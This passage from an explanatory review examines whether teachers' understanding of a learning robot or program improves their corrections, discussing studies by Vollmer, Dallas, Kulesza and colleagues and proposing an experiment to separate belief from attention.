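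Even a random gaze changed how people taught. Demonstrations for the robot with the random gaze were almost as long as those for the attentive one, and the difference was not significant. Vollmer and colleagues suggest that a random gaze still seems to open a channel of communication. People may therefore have been responding to the robot because it seemed alive rather than because they thought it understood.

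Vollmer and colleagues told people that a robot would try to replicate their movements. The robot copied the action after each demonstration, and people could show it again as often as they liked. But the researchers had decided in advance whether the robot would copy the whole movement or only move the object straight to its end position, and it never switched methods for the same action. People gave an average of 1.56 demonstrations when the robot copied the whole movement and 2.64 when it copied only the end position. The average was 2.99 when the movement mattered and the robot ignored it.

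Each person taught four actions under each method, giving about 17 demonstrations of eight actions. About nine of these were repeats, and none could change the robot's method. It was sensible to repeat a demonstration given what people saw, because a robot that wipes a window in one straight line seems to need another one. Their mistake was to think another demonstration could make a difference. But Vollmer and colleagues' main analysis covers people's movements and repetitions, so it doesn't establish how many believed the robot was improving.

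### When the robot updates and when it seems to

Dallas and colleagues use their scale of update times to describe this kind of mistake. The scale has four levels, ordered from never updating to updating continuously: no coupling, singular coupling, iterative coupling and step coupling. A researcher places each robot on the scale twice. The first placement records when the robot's model actually changes and what triggers the change. The second records when a teacher would think it changes, starting from the first visible sign of an update.

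| Robot | When it updates | When it seems to update |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The attentive humanoid in the study by Vollmer and colleagues | never | continuously |
| The robot that changed position between demonstrations in Hou and colleagues' study | once, after the session | after each demonstration |
| An arm that learns overnight | once, after the session | not at all that day |
| A robot that makes many small updates | continuously | only when its behaviour visibly changes |

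Some robots combine several learning schedules, which Dallas and colleagues call hybrid coupling. Their example is a robot that adjusts its grip continuously but updates its map of routes at the end of the day. A teacher who feels the grip improve may reasonably conclude that the robot is learning the route too, and keep correcting a path that can't change until the evening. Designers can make each process visible, which helps teachers understand the robot and what their input does, but often gives them more to do than if the processes were hidden.

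Dallas and colleagues trace these mistakes to expectations people bring from teaching each other. They draw on constructivism, an educational theory in which learners build knowledge through experience as it happens. On this view, even a failed attempt teaches the learner something, and a teacher expects to see the learner adapt during the lesson. Many robots instead treat the attempt as a data point to process later.

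The scale is new, and the analysis that accompanies it is preliminary. Dallas and colleagues selected 20 papers from the 195 references in one survey and say they did not attempt a systematic review. None of the robots in the 20 papers relied purely on continuous learning. Vollmer and colleagues' humanoid appeared to come closest, but it wasn't learning.

Three papers combined continuous learning with feedback at particular moments. Dallas and colleagues conclude from them that people give less redundant input when the timing of feedback fits the robot's learning. But the three systems also differed in the feedback they accepted and in who decided when to give it, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of timing.

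The second placement on the scale is also less direct than the first, because Dallas and colleagues inferred what teachers perceived from how each robot conveyed its updates. A robot may pause after every episode to show that it's learning, but its teacher may mistake the pause for a fault.

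## Whether better understanding is what improves the corrections

Robots that reveal what they have learned often end up with better reward estimates, but most experiments can't show why. The natural explanation is that their teachers understand them better and therefore choose better corrections, though the same improvement can come about in other ways.

### Four routes to a better reward

Suppose the coffee-carrying arm announces that it is unsure about distance from the laptop, and then learns a better reward than an arm that announces nothing. Any of these routes could explain the difference:

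| Route | What changes | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Belief | The teacher has a more accurate idea of what the robot has learned | The teacher had assumed that the robot avoids laptops, finds out that it doesn't, and demonstrates the detour |
| Attention | The teacher takes more care over a feature, whatever they believe about the robot | The teacher hears the word "laptop" and steers more carefully near it |
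| Interpretation | The robot draws better conclusions from the same input | The robot knows that it asked about the laptop, so it disregards a slight tilt of the cup |
| Amount | The teacher gives more input | The teacher gives five demonstrations instead of three because the robot seems interested |

What designers should do depends on which route matters most. If it is belief, they should make the robot's signals accurate and easy to understand. If it is attention, a list of the four features taped to the table might work as well as those signals. A better learning rule could improve how the robot interprets corrections without telling the teacher anything, and people can give more input simply because someone asks them to.

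Several experiments suggest that teachers' beliefs about the robot don't fully explain how well they teach. In the cup study by Merker and colleagues, naming the feature gave no advantage to a learner that didn't use the special weighting. Huang and colleagues found that the discrepancy could fall without the learner learning any better. In the puzzle game studied by Richter and colleagues, people taught better without reporting a better understanding of the robot.

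### What mediation means

A mediator is something through which a cause has its effect. If a display gives teachers more accurate beliefs, and those beliefs lead to better corrections, then belief mediates the effect of the display. In the simplest version, the total effect has two parts:

total effect = a × b + the rest

Here, *a* is how much the display improves the accuracy of teachers' beliefs, and *b* is how much the learned reward improves with each unit of accuracy among teachers who saw the same thing. The rest covers attention, interpretation and amount.

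Suppose two laboratories test the same display, and in both it raises the accuracy of teachers' beliefs by 0.20 and the learned reward by 0.10 (the numbers are invented). Let b be the effect of belief accuracy on the learned reward among teachers who saw the same display. In the first laboratory, b is 0.5, so more accurate beliefs account for 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.10, the entire improvement. In the second, b is zero because teachers with accurate beliefs do no better than those with inaccurate ones, so the improvement comes entirely from other effects of the display. The averages for each condition are the same in both laboratories, so comparing them can't show whether better beliefs improved the reward.

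To estimate b, researchers must measure belief and correction quality in the same people. Even then, b can be misleading, because the researchers didn't assign beliefs at random. As with the people who understood the robot's gaze in Huang and colleagues' in-person study, teachers with accurate beliefs may be more attentive in general, or giving good corrections may have made their beliefs accurate.

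### Understanding a music recommender

The most direct evidence comes from two studies of software. In *Tell Me More?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012) asked 62 people to personalise internet radio stations with AuPair, a music recommender. People could rate a song, say what was wrong with it (for example, that it was too mellow), or tell a station to prefer or avoid certain kinds of music.

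All participants had a 15-minute tutorial on how to use AuPair. Thirty of them, chosen at random, spent another 15 minutes learning how it worked, including how it decided that two artists were similar. Participants then used it on their own for several days.

Before and after this period, they answered six multiple-choice questions. Each described a goal, such as hearing more artists similar to the Beatles, and asked which of four actions would best achieve it. People also reported how many answers they could rule out, which gave a confidence rating from 1 to 4. A correct answer added this rating to their score and a wrong one subtracted it, so scores could range from −24 to +24.

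People who had received the explanation scored significantly higher both times. Using AuPair did not significantly change either group's average score. However, people without the explanation became more confident that they understood AuPair, from an average of 4.5 to 5.25 out of 7.

A high score did not predict success. People's understanding at the end explained only 2% of the variation in their satisfaction with the playlists, which was not significant. The clearer results concerned how much each person's score had improved since the first test:

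| Compared with improvement in understanding | Result | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feeling that the adjustments were worth the effort | explained 7% of the variation | 0.041 |
| Satisfaction with the playlists | explained 6% of the variation | 0.053 |
| Number of interactions, people with the explanation | correlation of 0.39 | 0.031 |
| Number of interactions, people without it | correlation of 0.01 | 0.952 |
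| Time spent using AuPair, everyone | correlation of −0.27 | 0.032 |

Kulesza and colleagues concluded that better understanding helped people adjust the recommender more efficiently. They considered whether using the controls had improved people's understanding, but thought this less likely because the correlation appeared only in people who received the explanation. This argument is weak because the correlations, 0.39 with the explanation and 0.01 without it, don't differ significantly in groups of this size (p is about 0.13). Using the controls might also have improved understanding only when the explanation had first helped people make sense of what they saw.

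None of the paper's results about understanding would remain significant after a standard statistical correction for the nine tests it lists.

The study also didn't measure whether people's corrections were good. Only the listener can judge a radio station, so the researchers relied on satisfaction and records of use. The count of interactions included skipping to the next song and looking up a song's features, so it reflects the amount of input more than its quality.

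### Correcting a text classifier

In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) measured success objectively. They gave 77 people with little or no programming experience 30 minutes to train a program that sorted messages into hockey and baseball folders. Each folder started with five labelled messages, and people had another 1,185 messages to work with.

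Thirty-seven people could only label messages by putting them in the right folder. The other 40 could also see which words had led to each prediction, and could add words, remove them, or change how much they counted. The program estimated how likely a word was to appear in a folder as

P(word | folder) = (p + F) / (Σp + ΣF)

where F is how often the word occurs in the folder's labelled messages, and the sums run over all the words the program uses. The number p is normally 1, which prevents any probability from being zero. When someone dragged a word's bar upwards, the program raised p for that word.

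In an invented example, the program uses 100 words, which occur 400 times in total in the hockey folder. Three of those occurrences are "goalie", so its probability is 4/500, or 0.8%. Labelling another hockey message that contains 50 occurrences of these words, one of them "goalie", raises the probability only to 5/550, or 0.9%. Dragging the bar until p is 21 instead raises it to 24/520, or 4.6%. With a label, the program must also infer which words mattered, much as a robot whose arm is pushed must infer which feature the teacher meant.

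These are the averages for the two groups. F1 measures accuracy from 0 to 1, and both wrong predictions and missed messages lower it.

| | Labels only | Explanations and word controls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Understanding, out of 24 | 10.4 | 15.8 |
| Messages labelled | 182 | 47 |
| Improvement in F1 per action | 0.16% | 0.34% |
| Final F1 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Final F1 if the program uses every word | 0.94 | 0.87 |

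The understanding test came after the task. People saw three short messages about swimming and tennis and were told that the program had learned only from these. They predicted how it would sort 12 more messages and explained why. A researcher who didn't know which version each person had used graded the explanations. Most of the difference between the groups came from words with no obvious connection to the topic, on which the groups averaged 6.8 and 2.8 out of 8.

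However, during the test, the group with explanations also had a chart of the important words, similar to the one in the program, so some of their advantage may have come from reading the chart rather than from a better mental model.

Across all 77 people, those who understood the program better tended to have trained a more accurate one (rank correlation 0.28, p = 0.013). Kulesza and colleagues take this to confirm a link between understanding and accuracy, but they pooled the two groups. People with explanations and word controls scored higher on both measures, which would produce a correlation even if understanding made no difference to accuracy within either group.

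The published test statistics imply a rank correlation of about 0.56 between group and understanding, and of about 0.59 between group and the final F1 of the programs people worked with. If understanding and final F1 were unrelated within each group, their correlation across all participants would be roughly 0.56 × 0.59 = 0.33. The reported correlation is slightly lower, at 0.28, so it gives no sign that, among people using the same version, those who understood it better trained it better. With 77 people, a modest link could still have gone unnoticed.

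The amount of input can matter a lot, as the last row of the table shows. The program normally used only a small set of words. When the researchers recalculated the results using every word in the labelled messages, the people who scored lower on understanding had better classifiers, because they had labelled almost four times as many messages. The word controls seem to have drawn people away from labelling. Three people who had the controls labelled no messages, while everyone without them labelled at least 56.

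For the same number of actions, people who could only label messages never did better than people with explanations and word controls, even when the program used every word. But the second group received the explanations and controls together, so the study can't show whether they understood better what to correct or just had a more precise way to correct it.

### What may not carry over to robots

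Neither study involved a robot or anything like guiding an arm. A person who raises the importance of "goalie" changes only that word's importance, whereas a push on a robot's arm may change several features at once. In the message-sorting program, people could also undo any change to the words and immediately see which predictions it had affected. A robot's teacher may know exactly what to correct and still correct it badly, which would weaken the connection between understanding and correction quality.

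People with word controls also gave far more input, averaging over 100 corrections (including labels), while participants in the cup study gave three demonstrations per task. With so few corrections, choosing the right one could matter more, so the connection between understanding and correction quality might be stronger than in the software studies.

The tests also measured different things. The questions about AuPair tested whether people knew how the recommender responded to their actions. The messages about swimming and tennis tested whether people knew how the program reached its predictions, but not whether they knew what their own program had learned about hockey. A robot's teacher needs both kinds of knowledge, and neither study measured how much people's beliefs about what their own system had learned differed from what it had actually learned.

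### The missing analysis for robots

A limited search of preprints found no robot study that ran a mediation analysis or correlated the accuracy of each teacher's beliefs with the quality of their corrections, though one may exist elsewhere. Richter and colleagues cite earlier work for the claim that the accuracy of a teacher's mental model significantly influences how well a robot learns from demonstrations. Hilpert and colleagues cite related findings that persistent teaching patterns correlate with robots' errors and with characteristics of the teacher, but these patterns don't show how accurate the teacher's beliefs are.

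Dallas and colleagues say that teachers gave redundant demonstrations because they couldn't tell what the robot knew. This is a claim about mediation, but it rests on comparisons between robots and between papers. Their review also describes a study in which robots that started with pretrained skills did better than one taught from scratch, although the interaction looked the same to the teacher. So learning can improve without any change in what the teacher sees.

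### An experiment that would separate the routes

An experiment could separate the routes by independently varying teachers' beliefs and attention. In the cup task, the researchers could start with a robot that has learned everything except to keep away from the laptop. Before each correction, the robot would report whether it has learned each of the four features. Half of the teachers would receive an accurate report. The other half would receive one that swaps two features, listing the laptop as learned and height as not yet learned. Both reports would include every feature, so neither would draw attention to the laptop just by naming it.

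Each teacher also draws a card that asks them to take particular care over either the laptop or height. They know that the card is random, so it tells them nothing about the robot. The researchers then calculate how much each correction improves the robot's estimate. The results might look like this, in bits per correction:

| | Card names the laptop | Card names height |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate report | 0.9 | 0.3 |
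| Inaccurate report | 0.8 | 0.2 |

In these invented results, an accurate report adds 0.1 bits and the right card adds 0.6 bits, and neither gain depends on the other. Attention would then have six times as large an effect as the report's accuracy.

To rule out the remaining explanations, every teacher gives the same number of corrections of the same length, and the robot always uses the same update rule, which does not take the teacher's report or card into account. The researchers could then apply a rule that does use the card to the same corrections, and any further improvement would come from how the robot interprets them. A separate group of teachers could decide when to stop, which would show whether accurate reports also change how much people teach.

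The researchers would also need to know whether the reports changed teachers' beliefs. To check, they could ask teachers before each correction to predict which of two paths the robot would take in four short tests, one for each feature. Self-ratings would be less reliable. Among 19 nursing staff in *Dynamics of mental models*, self-rated understanding of topics that a tutorial hadn't covered rose from 0.16 to 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1, but test scores on those topics rose only from 0.24 to 0.30, which was not a significant change.

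Teachers most need to know which feature the robot has wrong, since smaller errors in their beliefs may not change which correction they choose. Suppose 80% of teachers with the accurate report identify the laptop as the problem, compared with 30% of those with the inaccurate one. The accurate report then gives an additional 50% of teachers the right belief. It adds 0.1 bits on average across all teachers, or 0.2 bits for each teacher whose belief it changes. This calculation assumes that the report affects corrections only by changing what teachers believe.

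Asking teachers for predictions may itself remind them of all four features. The researchers could check this by leaving out the questions for a random half of the teachers and comparing the two groups' corrections.

The experiment would need many more people than most studies of robot teaching have had. Researchers would need about 98 teachers even to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.28 between belief and correction quality. With 12 teachers, as in the cup study, they would have the same chance only if the correlation were about 0.73.
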